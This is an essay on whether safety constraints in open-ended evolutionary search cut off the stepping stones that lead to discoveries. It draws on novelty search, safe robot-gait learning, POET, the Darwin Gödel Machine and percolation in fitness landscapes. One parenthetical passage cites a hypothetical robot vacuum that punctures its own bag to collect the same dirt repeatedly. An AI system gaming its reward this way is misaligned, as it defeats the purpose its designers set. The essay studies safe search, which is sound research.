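# Whether safety constraints cut off the stepping stones that open-ended search needs

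## What is a stepping stone, and where can a safety constraint act on a search?

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods meant to keep producing new and varied designs rather than pursue one fixed goal. The methods grew out of evolutionary algorithms, which imitate natural selection in software, and researchers now apply them to robots, game worlds and computer programs. Their advocates hold that breakthroughs tend to come through intermediate designs that looked useless at the time or broke the rules. If that is right, a safety rule that excludes such designs could also prevent whatever they would have led to. How much is lost depends on what the rule forbids, and the rule can be applied at several points in a search.

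### The loop, and the search for novelty

An evolutionary search repeatedly chooses some existing designs as parents, makes altered copies of them, tests the copies and keeps some for the next round. Smith, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, ran this kind of search on a real robot with four legs and twelve joints. Each design is a gait, specified by 24 numbers that set how far each joint swings, when in the cycle it swings and for how much of the cycle. The robot walks with each new gait for five seconds while a motion-capture system records where the robot ends up. Broadly, the search stores the gait in an archive if it takes the robot somewhere that the stored gaits do not. After two hours, the archive held enough different gaits for a route planner to get the robot through a maze.

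Algorithms of this type are called quality-diversity algorithms because they collect designs that are both varied and good of their kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which divides designs into cells by their features and keeps the best design found for each cell.

Novelty search drops the "good of their kind" part. In 2008 Lehman and Stanley, in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, proposed choosing parents purely for being different from what came before. The score of a design $x$ is its mean distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours:

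$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest design, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier designs that were highly novel when they first appeared. The distance is measured between the designs' behaviours and ignores the descriptions that produced them. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley suggest using the spot where it stops as its behaviour. Two quite different controllers that stop at the same spot then have the same behaviour, which keeps the number of new behaviours manageable. If $k$ is 3 and the three nearest stopping points are 10, 20 and 30 centimetres away, the score is their average, 20. A design that scores above a threshold enters the archive permanently, so the search gains little by returning to behaviours it has already found.

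The score depends on what a design did. A controller that has never run has no stopping point, so it has no score unless something else can predict where it would have stopped.

A stepping stone is a design that lies on the route to a later discovery, whether or not it is useful in itself. We can identify one only in hindsight. Lehman and Stanley argue that ordinary goals don't reward stepping stones. For example, a simulated two-legged walker that falls over on every attempt gets the same low score whether or not its legs have started to swing properly. They reward novelty instead, as a proxy for being a stepping stone. In their maze example, the first robots drive into a wall and stop, and novelty search rewards a robot for driving into a different wall, even one further from the exit. Once the search has used up the easy ways of hitting walls, a robot can only do something new by not hitting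 one straight away. The early crashes are therefore stepping stones, and in a simulator they do no damage.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, use "open-ended search" broadly, to cover both evolutionary and other methods. Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, set a stricter test that depends on an observer. If the observer's knowledge is fixed at any moment, some later product must always be harder to predict than the earlier ones, but if the observer keeps watching, its predictions must improve. The first condition rules out systems that stop producing novelty, and the second rules out noise. Existing algorithms do stop producing novelty, after a few days or weeks by Kenneth Stanley's estimate in an interview, SuperDataScience's *Open-Ended A.I* (2022), so the looser sense,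 search that is *meant* to keep going, is more useful here.

### Four points at which a constraint can act

A constraint divides designs into feasible ones, which satisfy it, and infeasible ones, which violate it, but this division doesn't determine what happens to the infeasible ones. A constraint can act at any of four points in the search loop, and the walking robot example can illustrate each.

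1. Which designs the search can generate. Smith and colleagues limited the range of every joint so that the legs could not strike the body, and limited the hips to make it less likely that the robot would turn upside down. No list of 24 numbers can express a gait outside those limits.
2. Which designs run. The robot trains inside a circle of half a metre's radius. Before each trial a program predicts where the gait would take the robot, and filters out gaits that would carry it over the edge.
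3. Which designs may be parents.
4. Which designs anyone releases for use. In the example, a rule at this point would decide which stored gaits the maze planner may draw on. It would leave the search itself untouched, and it would come too late for anything that broke along the way.

In the simplest algorithms, banning a design from running also bans it from becoming a parent, because it has to run to get a score and needs a score to become a parent. The robot's algorithm separates the two bans. It learns a model of the robot's movements from past trials (a set of neural networks that predict the next position from the current one) and then does most of its breeding "in imagination". It picks parents, alters them, predicts what the offspring would do and files them in a separate, imagined archive, all without moving the robot. *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*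 (Lim, Reichenbach and Cully, 2022), which introduced the algorithm, puts the safety filter after the breeding. A gait that would take the robot over the edge can therefore enter the imagined archive and have offspring there, and the robot can run any of those offspring that pass the filter. Neither team counted how many of the final gaits had a parent that was barred from running, so it's unknown whether such parents were of any use.

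The filter works on a safety margin. For a position $s$ and a set of unsafe positions $\Omega$, the margin is

$$\epsilon(s) = \frac{\mathrm{dist}(s,\Omega)-\beta}{\max_{s_i}\mathrm{dist}(s_i,\Omega)-\beta}$$

which is the distance to the nearest unsafe position, less a buffer $\beta$, as a share of the largest such value so far. A gait may run only if the margin at its predicted end point is above zero. The predictions are fallible. When Smith and colleagues switched off a separate recovery rule, which walks the robot back whenever it strays, the robot left the permitted area altogether after about 100 trials on average, and the filter delayed this only slightly. A ban on running that relies on a learned model is a ban on *predicted* harm.

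In *Guided Safe Shooting*, Paolo, Thomas and colleagues (2022) directly vary which candidates may be parents. They, too, try out candidates only in a learned model before the real system acts. In one version of their planner, only candidates with zero predicted safety cost may be parents, and random designs fill the gap if there are too few. Another version ranks all candidates on reward and cost together and breeds from the top, so a candidate that breaks the safety rule can still be a parent. Paolo and colleagues justify the second version by arguing that random replacements waste what the search has already learned.

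*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with the opposite combination. A four-legged robot learned varied ways of walking on real hardware, with a hand-written definition of a safe state that amounts to staying upright. Training pushes the robot away from falls but does not rule them out. When the robot enters an unsafe state, the record still goes into the data that train its model of the world, but not into the repertoire from which the program draws new skills to attempt. That repertoire is the nearest thing this system has to a stock of parents. The robot can therefore carry out an unsafe behaviour that leaves no descendants, whereas the imagined archive can breed from unsafe behaviours that were never carried out. Both policies could be called "search with a safety constraint", but they have very different effects on stepping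 stones.

### Unpromising, infeasible, unsafe

People in this debate also often conflate unpromising, infeasible and unsafe designs. An unpromising design scores low, while an infeasible design breaks a stated rule. Unsafe designs are the infeasible designs that are ruled out because running them could cause harm.

A gait that shuffles on the spot is only unpromising. A game level with no path from the entrance to the exit is infeasible but harmless, and a program can generate thousands of these levels and inspect them all. Some of the evidence for keeping candidates that violate constraints as parents, for example in the two-population algorithm FI-2Pop, comes from harmless problems like this.

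Unsafe designs can be the most promising ones. One of the test problems in Paolo and colleagues' work is a double pendulum that earns more reward the higher its tip swings, on a scale from 0 to 4. Everything above 3 is unsafe, so the best-scoring region is also the forbidden one. They compare this to a cooling system that uses the least power when the room is hottest, which is also when nobody can work in it.

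Nor is safety always a property of the design alone. The gait that carries the walking robot out of its circle from the edge is perfectly safe from the centre. (There are also harms that no rule covers. Ecoffet and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for dirt collected, that punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt for ever. No constraint helps there until somebody thinks to write it.)

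So even if low-scoring designs are common stepping stones, that is little evidence about whether unsafe ones are, because a low-scoring design can be run as often as anyone likes and an unsafe one can't. If infeasible game levels make good parents, that finding would apply to unsafe robots only to the extent that someone can tell, without a trial, how badly a controller breaks the rule, or at least what it would do.

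### Creativity against control

The dispute is usually framed as Ecoffet and colleagues framed it, as a basic tension in open-ended search between creativity and control. They ask whether anyone can constrain such a search so that its products are safe, and they doubt it mainly because the designer's influence is so indirect. In ordinary machine learning, the designer writes down a goal and the program optimises it. In open-ended search, the designer sets incentives for a whole system, such as "survive and reproduce", and hopes that some of what it produces is good. They compare two societies trying to develop a technology. In one, scientists study what they like and share everything, including weapons. In the other, an agency decides what everyone works on, and probably stifles the discovery it wants. They don't claim to know where the right balance lies, or even whether there is a good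 one.

Stanley put the point more strongly in the same 2022 interview, saying that the more one tries to secure safety through a constraint, the less creativity and exploration there will be. But he also said that constraints make open-ended search interesting. In natural evolution, every organism must carry the machinery to copy itself, which is a very demanding requirement. If organisms had needed only a certain body mass, the world would be full of inert blobs. The two remarks are hard to reconcile unless what a constraint requires matters more than how strict it is. Algorithms built on a minimal criterion, a pass-or-fail requirement that a design must meet before it may reproduce, test this idea.

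Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe the tension as a three-way trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. "Necessarily" seems too strong for their evidence. Their example is OpenClaw, an ecosystem of software agents that reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities in its public registry of skills. This shows growth outpacing security, but it doesn't show a safety rule preventing a discovery.

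Hughes and colleagues are more hopeful. They regard open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration, and suggest that methods for safe exploration in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, might also work for it. But Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that, in reinforcement learning, heavy penalties for early violations can trap a learner in a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but poor overall, and keep it out of risky regions where the rewards are high.

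The most testable part of the 2020 paper is what Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, the problem of finding desirable designs "without ever evaluating catastrophic ones" and of determining what resources this takes for a given level of confidence. They propose two benchmarks for it.

One reuses the innovation engine, an earlier system by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune. In that system, a neural network trained to recognise objects scores computer-generated images, and MAP-Elites keeps the best image for each kind of object. The experimenter would give the algorithm lists of wanted and forbidden categories, such as guitars and rifles respectively. The algorithm must choose which cells of the map to breed from so that the wanted categories reach a high standard and no good example of a forbidden one ever appears. This is stricter than a ban on running, since just finding a good rifle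 counts as failure. A poor rifle is allowed and could still be a parent.

The other, simpler benchmark is to use novelty search to discover as many new robot controllers as possible without ever evaluating one that crashes into a wall. This is awkward because, in Lehman's own example from 2008, novelty search started with controllers that crashed into walls. But the benchmark bans only evaluating such controllers, so one could still be used as a parent if there is some way to determine what it would do without running it.

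Nobody appears to have built either one as proposed. *OMNI* (2023), a paper on steering open-ended search by human notions of what is interesting, cites Ecoffet and colleagues and still calls the safe use of such algorithms an open research question. Sheth and colleagues, in a version of their paper for a 2026 conference, still ask for benchmarks made for open-ended systems.

The experiment closest to the wall benchmark is a simulation by Lim and colleagues, who do not mention the 2020 proposal. A six-legged robot had to learn to walk in every direction while staying inside a circle with a two-metre radius. Over runs of 10,000 trials, plain quality-diversity search took an average of 908 steps outside the circle, compared with one step for the version with imagined breeding and a safety filter. That version also covered slightly more of the range of possible behaviours than the same method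 without the filter. In rooms with up to 15 columns, it performed about as well as a rival method whose robot the experimenters reset after each collision.

In this case, safety came without any loss of discovery, but the circle rules out almost no gaits entirely. If a gait is too dangerous near the edge, the robot can try it once it is back in the middle. The constraint therefore mostly limits where the robot can use a gait, and few stepping stones were ever at risk. A rule against falling over would be a harder case, because a gait that topples the robot does so wherever it stands.

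## How good is the evidence that discoveries come through unpromising designs?

The case for protecting stepping stones begins with the claim that objectives can lead a search astray. An objective rewards designs for being close to the goal, but the route to an ambitious goal may pass through designs that are far from it. The reward then leads the search away from that route. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this deception. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around the fingers as the wearer pulls. To get out, the wearer must first push their fingers further in, even though pulling looks like progress.

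Nobody disputes that discoveries can come through unpromising designs, but it is harder to say how often they do. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm would not reach the goal in a reasonable time. Objectives therefore fail on deceptive problems by definition, but the definition doesn't show how common such problems are. Lehman and Stanley also offer a rule of thumb that deception becomes more likely as goals become more ambitious, which only experiments can support.

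### Mazes and walking robots

Lehman and Stanley first tested the idea in 2008 on a simulated robot in a maze, and their 2011 paper extends the test. The robot senses the distance to nearby walls and the rough direction of the exit, and a small neural network steers it for 400 time steps. The NEAT algorithm evolves the networks, which start simple and gain nodes and connections over time. The mazes have dead ends near the exit, and in the hard maze the search has to explore places much further from the exit than these dead ends before it can find the way.

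Lehman and Stanley changed only the rule for choosing parents. One version favoured robots that stopped close to the exit, another favoured robots that stopped somewhere new, and a control chose at random. The table gives the number of runs in which some robot reached the exit.

| Rule for choosing parents | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze without two outer walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
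| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | not tried |

Even in the medium maze, search guided by the objective needed three times as many trials on average as novelty search (56,334 against 18,274). In the hard maze it did no better than random choice, which is a clear case of deception. But Lehman and Stanley designed that maze to be deceptive, so the result proves that deception can happen and that novelty search can get around it, while giving little evidence of how common such deception is in real problems.

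In the last column, where the two walls are removed, novelty search did not do significantly better than objective-based search. Without the walls, a robot can always do something new by wandering into the empty space in a slightly different direction. So much of novelty search's success depended on a constraint, though one that limited where robots could go and not which of them could breed. Lehman and Stanley similarly suggest that a minimal criterion for reproduction may help in unbounded problems.

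The result also fits a theory from Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019). *Novelty Search: a Theoretical Perspective* argues that, in the long run, novelty search behaves like uniform random sampling of the possible behaviours. This is an achievement because a programmer can sample descriptions of designs directly but not their behaviours. It also helps explain the success in the hard maze, where the exit is one spot in a small enclosed space that the search eventually covers. On this account, the early crashes matter because they help the search spread out, and no particular crash need be especially promising. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020) hypothesise that novelty search also keeps favouring evolvable designs, roughly those whose offspring behave in many different ways, even after it has reached every part of the space. If so, some odd designs would be valuable in themselves because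 of the varied offspring they produce.

The results also depend on how the search measures difference. When Lehman and Stanley measured novelty by distance from the exit alone, so that robots on opposite sides of the exit could count as identical, the search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. Precision mattered much less. The search still usually succeeded with a grid of just 16 squares, although it took about three times as long. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* notes that someone has to choose a behaviour measure for each task, and needs prior knowledge to do so. In a maze, the natural choice is where the robot stops, which is also what the task is about. The person who sets up novelty search therefore generally takes the goal into account, even though the search itself ignores it.

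The second experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. A trial lasted 15 simulated seconds, or until the robot fell. Objective-based search rewarded distance walked, while novelty search compared the robots' positions second by second. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, compared with 2.88 for objective-based search. The best single gait covered 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 with objective-based search. More than 40% of the objective-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps, while 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait.

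This is the classic result that comes closest to a safety problem, because the owner of an expensive robot would want to forbid falling. Under novelty search, a new way of falling over can score as high as a new way of walking. But Lehman and Stanley didn't run a third version, a novelty search that couldn't breed from robots that fell. Without it, we can't tell whether the falls were necessary or whether removing the pressure to go far would have been enough. They also warn against reading the results as proof that novelty search is "better".

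### Picbreeder and the images nobody was aiming for

Picbreeder is a website where visitors breed images without a set target. They pick the images they like, the software alters the small neural networks that draw them, and anyone can continue from an image someone else bred. Some of the results are strikingly recognisable, and visitors often reached them through images that looked like something else.

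Woolley and Stanley tested this in 2011 by making finished images the target and seeing whether an algorithm could reach them. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper on combining novelty with objectives, reports that their algorithm, which scored images against the target, could not reproduce the originals at the same level of sophistication. Woolley and Stanley concluded that the objective pulls the search away from more interesting results.

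Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, returned to the same challenge with a quality-diversity algorithm, which matched the bred images far better than objective-driven search did. This is stronger evidence for stepping stones than the original failure, because a diverse search reached a target that a narrow one missed. However, the algorithm still uses the target, and it keeps an unusual design only if the design is good for its kind.

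Some of the original failure may have been due to a poor choice of objective rather than to having an objective at all. A pixel-by-pixel comparison is a crude measure of likeness. If a face moves slightly to the left, most of its pixels no longer match, although a person would say the picture had hardly changed. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney replaced the pixel comparison with a measure from a trained neural network that is closer to human judgements of similarity. They also used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to tune each new network after evolution had changed its structure. They tried this on five targets, four of them from Picbreeder.

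With the pixel objective, the standard algorithm produced simple, blurry images. With the perceptual objective, it scored 0.44 for similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Gradient descent raised this to 0.62, and adding extra inputs for drawing fine detail raised it to 0.71. Even the best images had the right shape but only some of the detail, so the search did not fully reproduce the targets. But it was goal-directed throughout, and it got much closer than the 2011 result suggested it would. Some of the apparent problem with objectives therefore came from the particular objective and optimiser used.

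The test also has a selection effect. Its targets are the few images that one community happened to reach and like, out of an enormous number of possible ones. If new visitors started Picbreeder from scratch with no target, they would almost certainly not reach those images either. The failure to re-evolve an image shows that it is hard to find on purpose what others found by accident, but not that searching without a purpose is a reliable way to find it.

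### POET: solutions that move between problems

In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) let the algorithm generate the problems as well as solve them. POET keeps a collection of obstacle courses, each with its own simulated two-legged walker. As it runs, it makes new courses by altering old ones, trains each walker on its own course, and occasionally tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visiting walker does better than the course's current walker, the visitor replaces it.

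One such exchange shows why this might help. On flat ground, a walker had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET then copied both the course and the walker, adding small stumps to the new course. The copied walker kept stumbling at first, but over several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. When it returned to the flat course, it replaced the croucher there, and with further training it reached a score of 349. Without the exchange, the croucher reached 309 after the same amount of training and never stood up.

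Wang and colleagues then tried to solve POET's courses directly. In five runs on each of three hard courses, with up to 16,000 training steps per run, the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, where 230 counts as solved. The walkers learned to move forward until they met a serious obstacle and then stand still. The scoring deducted 100 points for a fall, so a walker that couldn't yet jump did better by stopping.

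That detail matters for safety constraints because here a penalty for falling helped trap a search. Yet the walkers inside POET faced the same penalty and solved the courses. They could learn to jump over small stumps, where an attempt was less likely to end in a fall, before they met large ones. So the penalty hindered the search when it was combined with a single hard task.

A fairer comparison is with a gradual curriculum, which starts on flat ground and makes the course harder, moving toward the target, whenever the walker is ready. Wang and colleagues gave this method as much computation as POET had used to solve the same course. It often solved courses in the easiest of three difficulty classes but fell well short on the other two. But as with Picbreeder, the targets were courses that POET had already solved, and they acknowledge that POET isn't guaranteed to reach a goal set in advance.

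Their last control largely avoids this problem. They ran POET three more times with the exchanges switched off, and measured how well each version's solved courses covered a random sample of 3,000 possible ones. Without exchanges, coverage was significantly worse and POET solved no courses in the hardest class. This is good evidence that a solution to one problem can be a stepping stone to another in ways a designer would not have planned.

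But the stepping stones in POET are not bad designs. A walker moves to a new course only if it beats the walker already there, and a new course enters the collection only if a walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy. The upright walker was the best available on the course with stumps before it was the best on flat ground. It looked unpromising only in that nobody aiming for a faster walk on flat ground would have thought to add stumps.

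### Do good stepping stones score badly?

POET's success suggests a narrower version of the claim, in which useful intermediates are good at something, just not at the thing the searcher eventually wants. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, build this into an algorithm. They presume that the most useful stepping stones are local optima, so a design should compete mainly with its near neighbours. They define the effect of design $x$ on design $y$ as

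$$e(x,y) = f(x) - f(y) - d(b(x), b(y))$$

where $f$ is the score, $b$ the behaviour and $d$ the distance between two behaviours. If the result is zero or more, $x$ dominates $y$, and $y$ is the first to go when space runs out. A design that scores 10 dominates one that scores 7 if their behaviours are no more than 3 apart. If they are further apart than that, the weaker design is safe from it.

The rule corrects a fault in several earlier methods that mix novelty with an objective. In those methods, a small change in one design can cause the algorithm to delete an isolated design at the far end of the range, which might have been a stepping stone. Meyerson and Miikkulainen call this "spooky action at a distance".

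They tested the new algorithm on artificial landscapes. One was a chain of claw-shaped regions of increasing value, each with three toes. The diagonal toe scores highest but doesn't lead to the next claw. The tips of the other two toes score lower, but crossing a design from one with a design from the other can produce a design on the next claw. After 10,000 iterations, the average best score was 2.55 for search on score alone, 6.49 for novelty search and 22.41 for the new algorithm. In another landscape, with a region of useful peaks surrounded by noise, pure novelty search did slightly worse than search on score alone once there were 20 or more dimensions to explore (2.68 against 2.71).

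These tests show that an algorithm which protects stepping stones can exploit them where they exist. The tests can't show that stepping stones exist elsewhere, because Meyerson and Miikkulainen built them in. They say that stepping stones "abound" in the real world, but they assume this rather than demonstrate it. The claws also illustrate what sort of intermediate the algorithm protects. The two useful toes score less than the diagonal one but far more than the ground around the claw, which scores zero, and the route includes no completely useless designs.

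*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) examines the same question in simulated modular robots. It compares the ancestors of robots produced by MAP-Elites with those produced by two objective-driven algorithms, one of which also rewards diversity. The MAP-Elites ancestors were more diverse, as expected, but they also performed better. The study counts every ancestor as a stepping stone, regardless of performance. If the pattern holds generally, an archive helps by supplying a wider choice of good parents, which is different from the idea that breakthroughs come through designs that looked useless.

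The choice of baseline raises a further doubt. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023) points out that most studies compare quality diversity algorithms with single-objective search, and that notably few compare them with methods that pursue several objectives at once, which also tend to maintain a range of designs. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) considers such methods for deceptive problems. Much of the classic evidence shows only an improvement over single-objective search, which is a weak baseline.

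### Taking away a coding agent's weaker ancestors

The most recent evidence comes from programs that rewrite themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit code. The agent reads the log of a task it failed, proposes an improvement to its own code and makes the change. The system tests the resulting new agent on programming tasks and stores it in an archive. Any agent in the archive can be the next parent, but better ones are more likely to be chosen. Under the selection formula, an agent that solves half of its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth, if both have had equally many offspring.

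After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. Two of its ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. Zhang and colleagues take these dips as evidence for stepping stones, since a search that always built on the best agent so far might have abandoned the line. They also ran a version without the archive, in which each new agent that could still edit code replaced the last, and its score never rose above about 23%.

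This comparison removes the weaker ancestors, as the debate requires, but it also removes all selection on score. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) re-analysed the logs and noted that, in the version without the archive, every working agent replaces its parent, whether it scores better or worse. That version would do badly even if weaker ancestors were worthless, because it can't hold on to its best agent.

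He then asked how much of the result plain selection could explain. He simulated the runs on the assumption that the average edit neither helps nor harms, and took the spread of good and bad edits, the share of broken agents and the noise in the scores from the logs. The median best score was 51% with the archive, against 50% in the real run, and 24% without it, against 23%. Since the settings came from the same runs, this only establishes that selection among aimless edits *would be enough* to produce the pattern. It doesn't rule out a special role for weak ancestors. (The noise matters for the dips as well. He estimates that re-testing the same agent could move its score by around three points, so a shallow dip may not be a dip.)

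A better comparison would keep the archive and the selection on score, but use only the top-scoring agents as parents. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar greedy version. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026), which reviews the published results, reports that it also fell short of the full system. This is the best support in the set for keeping weaker agents as parents, but it is still thin. Nine in ten of He's simulated runs of the full system ended between 37% and 65%, with only luck separating them, so a single run of another version would have to score far lower to show that the version is worse.

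Later work hasn't yet separated the two explanations. *Hyperagents* (2026), which extends the Darwin Gödel Machine, includes a version in which each new agent replaces its predecessor, so a gap between that version and the full system would have the same two possible causes. In *SelfSearch* (2026), agents normally read records of earlier attempts before revising themselves. Without those records, the average success rate fell by 2.1 percentage points with one language model and 2.9 with another. The agents still inherited code from earlier generations, so the drop measures the value of the records rather than the value of building on weak designs. This distinction matters for safety because a record of a dangerous design is much easier to control than agents built from that design.

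### Low scores and prohibitions

In all of these experiments, the search could run the designs it produced. Robots hit walls and fell over, walkers failed to cross gaps, and coding agents with bad edits were tested in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can affect. The designs that turned out to be useful had low scores, or high scores on some other task, but none of them was forbidden.

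A safety constraint pushes the search away from certain designs, as the objective in the hard maze did, but on different grounds. The objective worked against every robot that ended up far from the exit, including all the robots on the only route there. A ban removes one class of designs and leaves the rest, including safe designs that score terribly, so a search for novelty can still move far from the goal through safe designs.

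In another respect a ban is harsher, because it leaves a design no chance of becoming a parent. Weak agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine kept a small chance, which may be enough over a long run to continue a line of descent. If every route to a discovery passes through the banned class, searching longer won't reach it.

Some of these searches included outright bans. POET rejects courses outside its range of difficulty, and the Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that can no longer edit code, even though another agent could in principle repair it. Both searches still found a good deal, but neither team reran its search without the ban, so nobody knows what the discarded courses and agents might have led to.

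Showing that a search needs forbidden designs would require running it twice, once with no restriction and once with a class of designs barred from breeding. The restricted run would have to miss discoveries that the unrestricted run makes. Experiments that block harmful mutations in simulated evolution come much closer to this test than any of the maze experiments.

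## When is a forbidden design the only way to a better one?

A ban on some designs prevents a search from making a discovery only if there is no practical way around them. To see when that happens, we can represent every possible design as a point, with a line joining any two designs that differ by a single change. A search that makes one change at a time moves along these lines, and a safety constraint removes the forbidden points.

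### Networks of permitted designs

The biologist John Maynard Smith used this picture in 1970, in *Natural Selection and the Concept of a Protein Space*. A protein is a chain of amino acids. Maynard Smith asked how evolution could get from one working protein to another by changing one amino acid at a time, given that natural selection weeds out proteins that don't work. He compared this to a game in which a player changes one letter at a time and every step must be a word: WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE. If a protein has $N$ neighbours, and a fraction $f$ of them work at least as well as it does, his condition for a network that evolution can travel is

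$$fN > 1$$

A chain of 100 amino acids has 1,900 neighbours, since each amino acid can change to any of 19 others. The condition therefore holds if more than one neighbour in 1,900 works.

Sergey Gavrilets and Janko Gravner make the idea more rigorous in *Percolation on the Fitness Hypercube and the Evolution of Reproductive Isolation* (1997). Percolation theory studies when randomly scattered open points form a connected network, such as pores that let water through rock. Suppose each design is a string of $L$ bits, with $L$ neighbours that each differ from it by one bit, and is permitted with probability $p$, independently of the others. If $p$ is well below $1/L$, the permitted designs form small, separate clusters. Once $p$ rises above $1/L$, one huge network contains a substantial share of them.

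For 100-bit designs the threshold is 1%. If 2% of designs are permitted, each has two permitted neighbours on average, and roughly four in five permitted designs belong to the huge network. A random ban could therefore remove 98% of all designs and leave most of the rest connected, because each design has so many neighbours that a few usually remain permitted.

But safety constraints remove designs that have something in common, rather than random ones, and these designs often lie next to one another. For example, a rule that forbids any 100-bit design with exactly 50 ones removes only 8% of designs. Yet it splits the rest into two halves with no path between them, because flipping a single bit can't take a design from 49 ones to 51. Natural landscapes are uneven too. *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (Canino-Koning, Wiser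 and Ofria, 2019) states that in most of them, the vast majority of neighbourhoods contain nothing that can reproduce. The share of designs that a constraint removes is therefore a poor guide to the damage, because a small ban that blocks every path between two regions can do more harm than a large one that leaves paths open.

### What it costs to jump over a forbidden design

A wall stops single steps, but most evolutionary algorithms can change several things at once. Suppose a search copies a 100-bit parent and flips each bit with probability 1/100. Design A is permitted, B is forbidden and C is the discovery. One particular flip turns A into B, and another turns B into C. To get straight from A to C, both bits must flip in the same offspring while the other 98 stay as they are:

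$$P(A \to C) = \left(\tfrac{1}{100}\right)^{2}\left(\tfrac{99}{100}\right)^{98} \approx \frac{1}{26{,}800}$$

If the search keeps B and always uses it as the next parent, each step needs only one bit to flip while the other 99 stay the same:

$$P(A \to B) = P(B \to C) = \tfrac{1}{100}\left(\tfrac{99}{100}\right)^{99} \approx \frac{1}{270}$$

| Forbidden designs in a row | Average offspring if the search must jump | Average offspring if it can breed from each one |
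|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26,800 | 540 |
| 2 | 2.65 million | 810 |

Each further forbidden design multiplies the cost of the jump by about 100, but adds only about 270 offspring to the stepwise route.

These figures assume one fixed route and don't count offspring in which any other bit has changed. They also assume the search breeds only from B once it has B, which favors the route through B. If it bred one offspring in ten from B and the rest from A, it would need about 2,700 offspring to reach C, still only a tenth as many as the jump needs.

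The assumption that there is only one route matters most. If the two flips can come in either order, there is a second intermediate, and if it is permitted, the ban on B slows the search very little. If both intermediates are forbidden, the search can flip some third bit, make the two required flips, and then flip the third bit back. With 98 other bits and two possible orders, there are 196 of these four-step detours. If a random half of all designs were permitted, at least one of these detours would almost certainly be open. The chance is about 76% with a fifth permitted and about 17% with a tenth, though there may also be longer detours. A particular detour takes about 1,080 offspring if the search keeps breeding from the latest design along it. That is twice as many as going through B takes, but a small fraction of the number needed for the jump.

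The search can also cross the wall at 50 ones fairly easily. From a design with 49 ones, 1,275 pairs of flips lead to a design with 51, so about one offspring in twenty crosses the wall. If the rule forbids everything from 48 to 52 ones, the search has to make at least six flips at once, and starting from 47 ones it would need on the order of 100,000 offspring. So a ban does the most damage when the forbidden region is wide, has few crossing points and cannot be bypassed.

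### Blocked paths and detours in real proteins

Biologists have mapped a few small regions of protein space in enough detail to count the evolutionary routes to a better protein. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied five mutations in a bacterial enzyme that together raise resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. The mutations can occur in 120 different orders, but natural selection favours an order only if every step raises resistance, which is true of just 18. The other 102 are ruled out by sign epistasis, where a mutation helps or harms depending on which others are already there.

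Although 102 of the 120 direct paths to the best enzyme were blocked, the other 18 reached it without any step that made the enzyme worse. Those 18 matter more for the question of bans, though the result is often cited to show how few routes evolution can take.

Wu, Dai and colleagues also looked at detours in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (2016). They studied four positions in a protein that binds to antibodies. Each position can hold any of 20 amino acids, which gives 160,000 variants, and they measured the great majority of them. They first examined direct paths, in which each position changes only once. In 29 sets of variants with a single peak, between 1 and 12 of the 24 direct paths to the peak were open.

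Elsewhere in the map, many direct paths were blocked because two changes were each harmful alone and beneficial only together. This matches the case of A and C when both intermediates are forbidden. Evolution could often get around the block by gaining a mutation and later losing it, or by passing through a third amino acid at the same position. The 2006 study allowed only two options per position, so it couldn't find detours through a third.

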